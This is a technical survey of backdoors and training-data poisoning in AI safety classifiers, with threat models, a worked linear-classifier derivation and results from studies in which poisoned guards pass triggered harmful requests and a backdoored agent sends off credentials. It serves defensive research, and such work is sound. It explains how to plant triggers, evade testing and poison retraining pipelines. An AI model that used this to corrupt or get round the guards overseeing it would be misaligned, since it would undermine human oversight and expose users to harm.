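# Backdoors and Training-Data Poisoning in AI Safety Classifiers

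## How a safety classifier can be corrupted before it is deployed

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that labels text safe or unsafe for another AI system. Companies place guards around the large language model that answers their users, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them. A guard's behavior depends on its training examples and on the file that stores its weights, the numbers set by training. Someone who tampers with the examples or the file can produce a guard that behaves normally in tests but labels harmful text safe whenever it contains a secret trigger.

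### What a guard does and how developers train one

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which classifies a user's request as safe or unsafe, from response moderation, which classifies the main model's answer, given the request. A prompt guard runs before the main model and can stop a request before any answer exists, while a response guard checks the finished answer or each piece of it as it appears. Most production systems now use both kinds of guard, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on an openly released response guard. A prompt guard has little to detect when some harmful answers result from requests that look acceptable, as in a conversation that escalates slowly. One model can do both jobs, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives one instruction for classifying the user's last query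 and another for the assistant's last response.

Developers usually build a guard by fine-tuning a base model, which means they take a general language model and continue its training on a smaller set of labelled examples. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 56,653 examples, of which 29,750 were prompts alone and 26,903 were prompts paired with responses. For each example, the guard computes a probability that the text is unsafe. A formula called the loss measures how far that probability is from the label, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the gap.

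Machines assign many of the labels. Choi and colleagues had three commercial language models label each example with a category of harm or as "unharmful", and kept only the examples on which at least two models agreed. People with banking experience then checked the financial part of the separate test set. An outsider who gets text into such a pipeline does not choose the text's label, but may well be able to predict it.

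The deployer, whoever runs the guard in a product, usually had no part in this work. Deployers typically download a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where developers share models. Lek and colleagues note that the labelled data used to train modern guards are often proprietary, in which case the deployer cannot inspect them.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

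Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term for both inserting and modifying examples. It reserves "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters.

Attackers can poison a safety classifier's training data for several purposes. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make the classifier flag harmless questions on a chosen subject. This makes the product useless for that subject and may push the deployer to loosen the classifier for everyone. The paper also studies backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic. In a safety classifier, the dangerous backdoor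 is one that causes unsafe content to be labelled safe.

In an evasion attack, by contrast, the guard has not been tampered with. The attacker changes only the input, for instance by rewording a harmful request until the guard passes it. This exploits a weakness that is already there, and the developer can look for it by trying similar rewordings. An attacker who plants a backdoor knows the weakness in advance, and a tester who has never heard of the trigger has no particular reason to try it. But NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because the attacker must plant the trigger and later send an input that contains it. The second step is easy with a public chatbot, since anyone can type a prompt.

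### What the attacker controls

A backdoor can enter through the training data, when an honest developer trains on poisoned examples, or through the distributed files, when the deployer downloads a corrupted checkpoint that the attacker produced. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* because researchers have used "poisoning" for both. An attacker who runs the training can write a new loss function as well as poison the data, while one who only contributes examples depends on someone else's training procedure to pick up the pattern.

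Attackers using these routes differ considerably in power. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in models that grade other models' output, sorts attackers by whether they choose the inputs, the labels and the subset of examples to poison. It puts someone who distributes poisoned weights in the same top category as someone with full control of the dataset. Splitting that category is useful for safety classifiers, because someone who edits weights directly may need no training examples.

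| Attacker's power | What the attacker decides | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying text | The wording of some examples; the developer's process sets the labels | Someone who posts web pages that a crawler collects, or sends prompts that a developer later trains on |
| Setting labels | Wording and labels, but not which examples reach the final training set | A dishonest annotator |
| Choosing which examples to alter | Wording, labels and the selection of examples | An insider with access to the whole dataset |
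| Editing weights | The finished parameters | The publisher of a checkpoint, or an intruder in the publisher's account |

Labels also affect how easily poisoned data can be spotted. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "clean-label" if every altered example still carries the label a human reader would give it, and "dirty-label" if the attacker changes labels. A reviewer reading the training data might notice a plainly harmful request marked safe, but a clean-label attack adds no mislabeled examples to notice.

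Huang and colleagues consider an attacker with less power than any annotator. The attacker's text can enter the training set only as examples of the unsafe class, and he cannot change the labels or the safe examples. Huang and colleagues found that he could still plant a backdoor that makes the guard miss harmful requests, although one would expect him only to be able to make it stricter. A very simple classifier partly explains why.

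### Why a mark seen only in safe examples becomes evidence of safety

Take a guard that checks a text for a list of features and adds up their weights:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here xⱼ is 1 if feature j occurs in the text and 0 if it does not, wⱼ is that feature's weight, and b is a constant. The guard converts the score s into a probability that the text is unsafe, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and answers "unsafe" when p exceeds one half. Let the training label y be 1 for unsafe examples and 0 for safe ones. With the usual loss for such a classifier, each training example changes each weight by

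change in wⱼ = η (y − p) xⱼ

where η is a small positive step size.

Now suppose a rare mark occurs only in examples labeled "safe". For each of these, y is 0, so the mark's weight changes by −ηp, which is always negative because p is always above zero. No unsafe example raises the weight again, because xⱼ is 0 in all of them. The weight keeps falling until training stops or a penalty on large weights halts it. Ordinary text doesn't contain the mark, so the mark's term in the sum is zero and its weight doesn't affect the score.

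For example, suppose b is −3, the weight for harmful content is +6, and training has driven the mark's weight to −7. A harmless text scores −3, which gives a 5% probability of being unsafe. A harmful text scores +3, which gives 95%. A harmful text with the mark scores −4, which gives about 2%, so the guard passes it.

The update rule also gives one reason why control over labels helps an attacker so much. The push on the mark's weight is proportional to p, which starts near 95% for marked harmful text falsely labelled "safe", compared with about 5% for marked harmless text. The push from the mislabelled text is therefore about nineteen times as strong. Mislabelled examples also lower the weight for harmful content, which makes the guard somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, but correctly labelled examples outweigh them when they are few.

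None of this requires an attacker. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, treat a backdoor as a deliberate version of a familiar accident. Models trained to compare pairs of sentences have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they meet a negation word such as "nobody", because the two go together in the training data. He and colleagues measure the association by a simple share:

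share of feature a with label y = (examples that contain a and have label y) / (examples that contain a)

Among a safety classifier's training examples that contain a given ordinary word, the share labeled safe should be close to the share in the whole dataset, but among examples that contain a planted trigger, it is close to 1.

In this account, only the contrast between safe and unsafe examples matters, and an attacker who writes unsafe examples influences one side of that contrast. Huang and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for their own result, that a feature found in safe examples but never in similar-looking unsafe ones becomes a strong sign of safety.

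Real guards are neural networks, which learn their own features during training. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived an exact solution for a classifier with a single learned quadratic feature, which is closer to a real guard than a purely linear classifier is. Their attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those examples by a trigger of strength α and flips their labels. For small π, the loss of clean accuracy is of order π², so halving the poisoned share cuts the loss to about a quarter. In a purely linear classifier, the required α grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. With the learned feature, the required α grows as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. Feature learning also made the attack easier in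 experiments with networks on synthetic data and three image datasets. Text has no exact counterpart to trigger strength, so the exponents do not carry over to text guards, though the direction of the effect probably does.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The attacker does not need any individual training examples, but must know a bound on the size of the inputs, the number of training examples and the training method. If the poisoned example points in a direction that the clean data never use, the poisoned and clean models give the same outputs on all ordinary inputs. In their bound for the linear classifier, the magnitude of the poisoned example must grow with the size of the training set,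 and they do not examine whether an outlier filter would remove it. Someone who contributes text to a guard's training set cannot increase an example's magnitude at will, so the theorem is weak evidence about how many examples an attack on a real guard would require.

### Measuring a backdoor

Five ratios describe an attack on a guard:

- Poisoning rate = training examples that the attacker supplied or altered / all training examples
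- False negative rate = harmful inputs that the guard labels safe / all harmful inputs
- False positive rate = harmless inputs that the guard labels unsafe / all harmless inputs
- Attack success rate = harmful inputs with the trigger that the guard labels safe / all harmful inputs with the trigger
- Clean accuracy = inputs without the trigger that the guard labels correctly / all inputs without the trigger

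The attack success rate is a false negative rate on a special set of inputs, and it means little without the ordinary false negative rate, because even guards without a backdoor miss a lot. The guard that Lenin and colleagues released missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, and 6.4% of those in another, XSTest-Response. Its false positive rates were 4.9% and 5.4%. An attack success rate of 30% would therefore be no sign of a backdoor on the WildGuardTest responses but would be alarming on XSTest-Response. Tong and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measure, since the output an attacker wants can also occur without an attack.

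Poisoning rates need the same care, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many examples are poisoned. One per cent of the 6,000 training examples in the experiments by Huang and colleagues is 60. One per cent of the 584,575 English responses behind HaloGuard 2.0 would be more than 5,800, which would be much harder to insert unnoticed.

### What a trigger does to test scores and to the whole system

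Clean accuracy is the figure that a deployer can most easily check, and a rare trigger barely touches it. Suppose, for illustration, that a trigger occurs naturally in one prompt per million and that a test set holds 5,000 prompts drawn independently from the same traffic. The probability that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000 ≈ 0.5%

Even then, the backdoor causes an error only if the prompt is also harmful, and one error in 5,000 lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Actual test sets are about this size or smaller. The six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used hold between 400 and 5,978 responses each, and the test set of Choi and colleagues has 2,275 items. A tester would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including one such prompt.

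A common trigger is easier to find by chance. If the trigger is a topic that appears in one prompt in a hundred, the same 5,000 prompts contain about 50 cases. If half of those are harmful, the backdoor adds at most about 25 errors, lowering accuracy by up to half a percentage point. The overall score would still look healthy, but a careful tester who broke down the errors by topic could notice the cluster.

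The damage to a product depends on the main model as well. Suppose, again for illustration, that the main model complies with 5% of harmful requests and that a prompt guard misses 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If a trigger raises the guard's miss rate to 95%, the share becomes

0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 475 now succeed, up from 25. The main model still refuses the rest, so a corrupted prompt guard cannot raise the success rate above 5% unless the trigger also weakens the main model.

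Independence here means that the main model is no more likely to comply with a harmful request that gets past the guard than with any other harmful request. This assumption is doubtful because a clever rewording may defeat both the guard and the main model. If the same 5% of requests defeat both, then 5% succeed even with a guard that has no backdoor, and the backdoor adds nothing. Assuming independence therefore overstates the backdoor's effect if the two failures tend to coincide. The trigger can also change what the main model does, for example if an odd writing style makes it more likely to refuse.

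A response guard adds another layer. If it also misses 5%, independently of the other layers, 0.0125% of harmful requests succeed when neither guard is corrupted and about 0.24% succeed when the prompt guard is backdoored, so much of the protection survives. If the deployer uses one corrupted checkpoint as both guards and the trigger works on both, the success rate returns to about 4.5%.

### Why a response guard is harder to reach

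A trigger in the user's prompt has no effect on a guard that reads only responses, so the trigger has to appear in the text that the main model writes. Tong and colleagues faced this problem because the models they attacked grade finished answers. They assumed that the attacker also controls the model under evaluation, and they trained that model on data in which every example contained the trigger, until it always produced it. An outsider using a chatbot has no such control, and needs the main model to comply and to reproduce the trigger in the same answer. If, purely for illustration, the trigger appeared in one harmful answer in five, the guard's overall miss rate would rise from 5% to 23%, well short of the 95% it would reach if the trigger appeared in every one. A topic or style used as the trigger should carry over from request to answer more readily than an arbitrary string of characters.

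Most response guards also read the prompt. Lek and colleagues include it in their definition, since "Sure, here is the recipe" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Lenin and colleagues tested how much their guard's label depended on the answer by building pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. The first version of the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned to base its labels mostly on the prompt, because 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token (a word or piece of a word), and the prompt alone predicted the label well. A trigger placed in the prompt could plausibly reach such a guard without help from the main model. Lenin and colleagues then trained a corrected version with 106,043 additional responses, in which every safe answer was paired with an unsafe one written for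 the same prompt.

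## Experiments that poison a guard's training data

The linear guard above learns a trigger whenever a mark appears only in safe examples. Several research groups have tried to plant triggers in real guards. The attackers in these experiments controlled quite different parts of the training data, and the damage varied with how much control they had.

### Attackers who can change labels

Tong and colleagues compared attackers of different strength most directly, though mainly on a model that grades answers from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 100,000 graded answers and selected 10% of the data for poisoning. To imitate an attacker who can only post text on the web, they added the trigger to answers that already had the top grade. To imitate a dishonest annotator, they added the trigger to randomly chosen answers and set their grade to 5. To imitate the strongest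 attacker, they did the same but chose only answers with lower grades, so that only the trigger could explain the new grade.

Tong and colleagues then counted how often the grader gave the top grade to 80 test answers that contained the trigger. When the trigger was a rare word, the unpoisoned grader never gave them the top grade. After poisoning, the rate was 1.25% (one answer) for the web attacker, 25% for the annotator and 93.8% for the attacker who picked the examples. When the trigger was a writing style, the rate was 85% for the annotator and 62.5% for the attacker who picked the examples, so extra access did not always help.

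The web attacker's failure fits the linear model, in which a correctly labelled example pushes the trigger's weight far less than a mislabelled one. But the comparison with the other two attackers is not quite fair, because he probably altered only about a fifth as many examples. The grades in the training data were evenly spread, so only about a fifth of a random selection would have had the top grade.

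The test on a guard takes up much less of the paper. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a model they call Llama-3.1-1B-Guard and measured how often it labelled harmful inputs containing the trigger as safe.

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 45.03% | 82.87% |
| Clean accuracy | 92.72% | 92.74% |

The paper gives the final figure as 89% in the abstract and as 82.9%, 83% and 83.9% in different parts of the text. The table gives 82.87%, which agrees with most of the figures in the text and is the only one with a baseline beside it.

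Before poisoning, the guard already passed 45% of the triggered harmful inputs. The backdoor raised this to 83%, an increase of 38 percentage points, so the guard now missed about 69% of the triggered inputs it used to catch. This is a serious failure, but readers who see only the 83% and assume a baseline near zero will overestimate it.

The 45% is also hard to reconcile with a clean accuracy of nearly 93%. If the unpoisoned guard missed 45% of all harmful inputs, such inputs could have made up at most about 16% of the test set. Otherwise the trigger must have made even the unpoisoned guard miss more of them, so part of the effect is ordinary evasion. Tong and colleagues do not say in the case study how large the guard's training set was or which of the three attackers they had in mind, so readers cannot convert the 10% into a number of examples.

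Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the same kind of attack from a much lower baseline. The target was a guard against prompt injection, which is text that tries to replace a model's instructions. Lelle built the guard by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model, on 546 labelled prompts. The poisoned examples were copies of real attacks with the trigger added and the label changed to harmless. Without poisoning, the guard missed one of 60 triggered attacks (1.7%).

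Ten poisoned examples had no effect. Fifteen gave an average attack success rate of 31%, and twenty gave 73%. With twenty-five, about 4% of the training set, the guard let through every triggered attack. Clean accuracy stayed around 95% throughout. In the middle of this range, the result depended heavily on chance. Three training runs with 22 examples averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 22 points, probably because some of the randomly chosen attacks were more effective for training the guard to respond to the trigger.

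The threshold also depended on the model and the trigger. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 needed fewer examples, reaching 58% with five and saturating by fifteen. A longer trigger made of common words reached only 79% with twenty-five. Lelle used a single small dataset, and the test set is so small that one attack shifts the rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the jump from nearly 0% to 100% is far too large to be noise.

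### Repairs that Tong and colleagues tried

Tong and colleagues tested three ways of removing a backdoor from their graders. The first, merging, averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model. They merged the grader that gives marks from 1 to 5 with one that picks the better of two answers, although both contained a backdoor. The second, further fine-tuning, continues training on clean data in the hope that the model forgets the trigger. The third, example-based prompting, adds five worked examples with written reasoning to the grader's prompt.

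| Repair | Attack success rate, grader giving marks | Attack success rate, grader choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Merging | 0% | 58.8% |
| Further fine-tuning | 6.25% | Not reported |
| Example-based prompting | 75.0% | 93.8% |

These figures are for the strongest attacker. Merging raised the first grader's clean accuracy from 45% to 53.8%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 35%. The abstract's claim that merging brings attack success to near 0% holds for only one grader. On the grader that chooses between answers, the strongest attacker still won most of the time after merging, and merging raised the web attacker's success rate from 31.2% to 46.2%.

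Tong and colleagues tried none of these repairs on the guard. Merging would also be awkward for a deployer, who would need a second model built from the same base model and would have to hope that it does not contain the same trigger. Merging worked on one grader, so it is worth testing on guards, but that result is not yet enough to rely on.

### Guards that developers retrain on newly found attacks

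An attacker who can mislabel training examples already has access to the developer's process. Huang and colleagues found that an outsider could poison the training data through a method for keeping guards up to date.

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model gives an answer it should refuse. A guard trained last month may miss one invented this week, and collecting thousands of examples of the new attack takes time. In 2024 Peng and colleagues proposed a quicker method called Rapid Response. The developer first finds a few jailbreaks that got past the guard, by checking the main model's answers or through human review. A separate language model, the generator, then writes many variations on them. The developer labels the variations unsafe, mixes them with ordinary safe prompts and fine-tunes the guard on the result. The guard thus learns to recognise similar attacks from a few real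 examples.

Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted the method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, introduced in 2025, and that OpenAI has proposed similar schemes for agents. Two of the paper's authors list Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on their own reconstruction of the method, not on any company's live system. They used Llama Guard 4, an open Meta model with 12 billion parameters, as the guard and Google's Gemini models as the generator.

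The training set contained 3,000 safe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 3,000 unsafe prompts from the generator. The unsafe prompts came from 900 jailbreaks, 300 for each of three attack methods. PAIR uses a language model to reword a request repeatedly until the target complies, Crescendo approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns, and Cipher encodes it.

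The attacker only submits jailbreaks, each with hidden text that leads the generator to write training examples of the attacker's choosing. The developer collects a jailbreak only if it is harmful enough. A checking model classified 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of the unaltered ones, so the poisoned ones would have passed this check at least as often.

The generator uses each submission three or four times, so eighteen submissions become 54 to 72 poisoned examples, or about 1% of the 6,000. This is an upper limit, because the hidden text sometimes fails. The eighteen submissions are 6% of the PAIR jailbreaks in the experiment. The number an attacker would need against a real service depends on how many jailbreaks the developer collects in total and what share of the attacker's submissions are among them.

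### How many attacks the poisoned guard missed

To make the guard miss attacks, Huang and colleagues chose a theme that ordinary users sometimes mention. Their poisoned examples looked like ordinary safe prompts that didn't mention the theme, and the pipeline labelled them unsafe. Among ordinary-looking prompts, the theme then appeared only in those labelled safe, which teaches a guard to treat the theme as a sign that a prompt is safe.

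The clearest comparison with a clean baseline used a theme from popular fiction as the trigger. When the trigger preceded plainly harmful requests, the poisoned guard missed 87% of them, while a guard retrained without poison missed 6%. On PAIR jailbreaks that a language model had rewritten around the theme, the poisoned guard missed 55% and the clean guard missed none. Inserting names from the same fiction without connecting them to the jailbreak text had little effect, with miss rates of 14.7% for the poisoned guard and 5.3% for the clean one, which suggests that the poisoned guard had learned something closer to a topic than a list of words.

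Two other triggers, both common kinds of instruction, support this reading. With one of them, the guard missed 96% of plainly harmful requests, and with a reworded version that never appeared in training, it missed 98%. If a developer identified and blocked the exact trigger, paraphrases could still activate the backdoor.

The miss rates varied widely between kinds of attack. With the other instruction as the trigger, the guard missed 73% of plainly harmful requests, between 22% and 66% of PAIR and Crescendo jailbreaks, and no Cipher jailbreaks. A longer paraphrase raised these rates to 98% for plain requests and 41% to 67% for the three kinds of jailbreak. When the attacker submitted Cipher jailbreaks instead of PAIR ones, the guard missed 89% of plain requests, 66% of PAIR jailbreaks, 50% of Cipher jailbreaks and 18% of Crescendo jailbreaks with an unseen trigger.

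The headline figure of 96% overstates how much the backdoor would increase the harmful answers users get from a whole product. The guard's miss rate was highest for plainly worded requests, which the main model is most likely to refuse on its own. For jailbreaks, which are built to get past the main model, the guard's miss rate was often closer to one half.

A developer would have had trouble noticing the poisoning, because every poisoned guard had passed a sensible test. Huang and colleagues trained each guard until it recognised at least 90% of a held-out set for each attack method, and only then tried the trigger. They also compared the trigger with random text of the same length. In the upper layers of the network, harmful prompts with random text still looked like harmful prompts, while those with the trigger moved towards the region that safe prompts occupy, so extra text alone does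 not explain the misses.

Huang and colleagues also planted the backdoor without hidden instructions to a generator, by placing the poisoned examples directly in the unsafe class, again at 1%. On Llama Guard 4, the miss rate rose to between 94% and 100% on jailbreaks but was lower than before on plain requests, at about 62%. Direct placement also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a Meta classifier with 86 million parameters, about 140 times smaller than Llama Guard 4. An attacker could therefore use any process that takes unsafe examples from strangers, but would need to get the harmless-looking poisoned text accepted as unsafe.

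### How many harmless prompts the poisoned guard blocked

An attacker can use the same route to make the guard block harmless prompts. This is easier because the pipeline already labels everything he contributes as unsafe, so he only needs to fill his examples with the feature he wants the guard to block.

Huang and colleagues used 1% poisoning to make the guard flag every multiple-choice question in their test, while clean guards flagged almost none. When they targeted school and university subjects, the false positive rate averaged 77.8% across five of these, ranging from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law. It averaged 4.7% for subjects they had not targeted. When they targeted the name of one AI product, the guard blocked 95% of prompts that mentioned it, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned either of two competitors.

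A narrow attack of this kind could go unnoticed for some time because most users would never encounter it, whereas a broad one would be obvious. When the attack targeted ordinary prompts in general, poisoning 5% of the training data produced false positive rates of 39% to 50% on four test sets, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for the clean guard. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of up to 88% with 1% poisoning.

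The hidden instructions matter much more for these attacks than for the backdoor. When Huang and colleagues worked the product names into the submitted jailbreaks without hidden instructions, the false positive rates on prompts that mentioned those products were between 6% and 9.5%. The generator's variations presumably kept other features of the jailbreaks, which were better signs of harm for the guard to learn from than the product names.

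### Two defences for the retraining process

Huang and colleagues first tried using a small Gemini model to screen each incoming jailbreak for signs of tampering. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean ones. For some versions of the attack, it missed up to 24%.

If those rates held, an attacker would have to send about 175 submissions to get 18 past the screen. That is considerably more work, though perhaps still feasible for someone who can automate it. The estimate also assumes that the developer discards flagged submissions. Removing only the suspicious part worked badly, leaving 35% of the correctly flagged submissions empty and remnants of the hidden text in 56%. Discarding the submissions means losing any real jailbreaks the attacker used as carriers, but this is usually a small loss.

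The other defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. In the attack on legal questions, the false positive rate fell from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tested the defence only on this attack, not on the backdoor that hides harmful requests. They also used fixed, handwritten attacks, and they expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better, as has happened with other prompt injection defences.

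An injection-resistant generator still seems the more useful of the two, because it removes the step that lets an outsider control the content of the training examples. It would not stop poisoned text from entering the unsafe class another way, such as through a purchased dataset. Before publication, Huang and colleagues notified the developers they thought their findings might affect and received approval to publish.

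### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

The poisoning rates in these experiments are 1%, 4% and 10%. A large training set protects a developer only if an attacker needs to poison a given share of the data rather than a given number of examples.

In the linear guard, examples without the mark never change the mark's weight, so adding clean examples does not undo the effect of the marked ones. This is a reason to expect the number of marked examples to matter.

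Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents it worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

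They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers make guards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and mixed in different amounts of harmless data. The result depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of harmless data. Each run also included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests that had no trigger and were refused, so the model always had a clear contrast to learn from.

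*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from the figure of 250, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Later experiments support this caution, since the required number varied greatly with the behaviour.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor that made Llama models agree to harmful requests after fine-tuning on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The backdoor needed about 50 poisoned examples at every dataset size tested. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to train a more complicated backdoor into an agent, a model that runs commands on a user's machine. The backdoor was meant to make the agent add a hidden command that sends off the user's credentials. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned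 and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Guard labels attacks harmless | About 25 | 546 examples, not varied |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Chat model agrees to harmful requests | About 50 | Datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
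| Souly and colleagues | Model writes gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Agent runs a hidden command | About 1,000, never below 750 | 795 to 3,181 examples |

The share of poisoned examples did matter in the agent experiments. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent tended to run the hidden command even without the trigger. Among models with a working backdoor, 31 of 36 did not run the command on ordinary requests when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they were not. A large and careful dataset can therefore help an attacker, who wants the guard to behave well in tests, because the clean data keeps the backdoor hidden.

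Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, show that a backdoor can require much more poisoned text when the behaviour is difficult and the poison enters early. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of general training text, about 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was made of rare characters, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of test prompts. When the trigger was ordinary file paths, it did so on 92.7% of prompts, and the two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. The backdoor survived the later training on clean data, but a constant number of poisoned documents, such as 250, is not a general law.

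A guard's task is at the easy end of this range because it only has to produce one label instead of another, and the 25 examples that Lelle needed are consistent with that. If success depends on the number of mislabelled examples rather than their proportion, 25 to 60 might be enough even among the 584,575 responses behind HaloGuard 2.0, where they would make up about 0.01% or less. This is a plausible extrapolation from chat models and agents, but none of these experiments tested it, because neither Lelle nor Huang and colleagues varied the amount of clean data.

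The attack on Rapid Response may not follow the same rule. Its poisoned examples do not contain the trigger, so the argument from the linear guard does not apply to them directly. They make ordinary-looking prompts seem unsafe unless the theme is present, and each additional safe prompt without the theme counteracts this, so the poisoned share of the training data could well matter more here. Huang and colleagues suspect that safe examples would help only if they outnumbered the poisoned ones by orders of magnitude, but their main experiments used the same 6,000 examples throughout.

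If a developer accepts labels from outsiders, it is safer to assume that extra clean data will not dilute the poison. It makes more sense to cap the number of examples each contributor can supply than the percentage, since a 0.1% cap would still allow more than 500 examples into a dataset the size of HaloGuard's.

### Poisoned benchmarks and the data that improves scores

An attacker also has to persuade a developer to use the poisoned data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that an attacker could do this by offering a better score on a public benchmark. Developers compare models by these scores and look for training data that raises them. An attacker could therefore publish a dataset that improves the score and also plants a backdoor, or publish a poisoned benchmark and wait for developers to train on it.

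Wu and colleagues tested the idea on two open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The tasks were answering general-knowledge questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless questions on sensitive subjects that a model may wrongly refuse. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data, depending on the task. In all 30 combinations of model, task and scenario, the benchmark score went up and the backdoor attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.

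The most worrying case is when only the training data is poisoned and the benchmark has not been tampered with. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, scores rose by between 2 and 37 percentage points, and attack success was at least 91.7%. The higher scores came from the clean examples, since the gains shrank as the poisoning rate rose. Because such a dataset does improve the model at the advertised task, checking for improvement does not reveal the poisoning.

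When the attacker controlled the benchmark's test questions, the attack worked only if a developer trained on them. This is bad practice, but some developers do it, sometimes indirectly by having a language model write new training examples based on the test. Wu and colleagues had models paraphrase the poisoned questions, then removed paraphrases that were too close to the originals. Attack success still reached at least 90%.

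The paraphrasing removed almost all rare strings and invisible characters used as triggers, but a topic survived in more than 99% of examples and a way of formatting the answers survived in all of them. Developers often use language models to generate or rewrite training data for guards. Rewriting should remove a meaningless string that an attacker has inserted, but it offers little protection against a trigger that is part of the text's subject matter.

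The sentiment results also suggest that an attacker may need varied poisoned examples, not just many of them. With 100 different poisoned tweets in the training data, attack success was at least 99%. When Wu and colleagues instead built about 200 training examples by repeating or paraphrasing 50 poisoned tweets, attack success stayed below 8%. They suggest that the narrower range of content made the trigger harder to generalise. If so, the number of poisoned training examples is at best a rough guide to whether an attack will succeed.

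Two standard filters failed to find the poisoned examples. The first flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. When set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned knowledge questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. The second flags examples that the trained model still fits badly, on the theory that wrong labels are hard to learn. But the poisoned examples were easier to fit than the clean ones, because the trigger predicted the label so well. Wu and colleagues note that a filter that flags unusually easy examples might do better.

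The researchers did not test a guard, ran each configuration only once and did not measure whether real developers would adopt the data. Their sentiment classifier is the closest to a guard because it also reads a text and returns a label. Its backdoor worked at least 99.7% of the time in the main experiments. The attack was much weaker, working 30% of the time or less, when they trained models on pairs of better and worse answers. But developers train most of the guards described here directly on labels, so that result offers little reassurance about them. Guard developers also compare their models on public benchmarks, so they have the same incentive to adopt a dataset that raises scores, even though a higher score does not show that the dataset is safe.

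## Experiments on tampered checkpoints and model files

An attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint controls its training. The attacker can poison half of the examples, since nobody else will read them, and test the trigger before releasing the file. If a deployer runs that file unchanged, the backdoor works as it did in the attacker's tests.

Many deployers change the model file. They may fine-tune it on their own examples, use it to train a smaller model, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. A backdoor in the file is then useful to an attacker only if it survives these changes, just as a backdoor in a published base model must survive the guard's training. Most experiments on tampered files measure whether the backdoor survives, but few used anything like a guard.

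### A toxicity classifier that kept its backdoor

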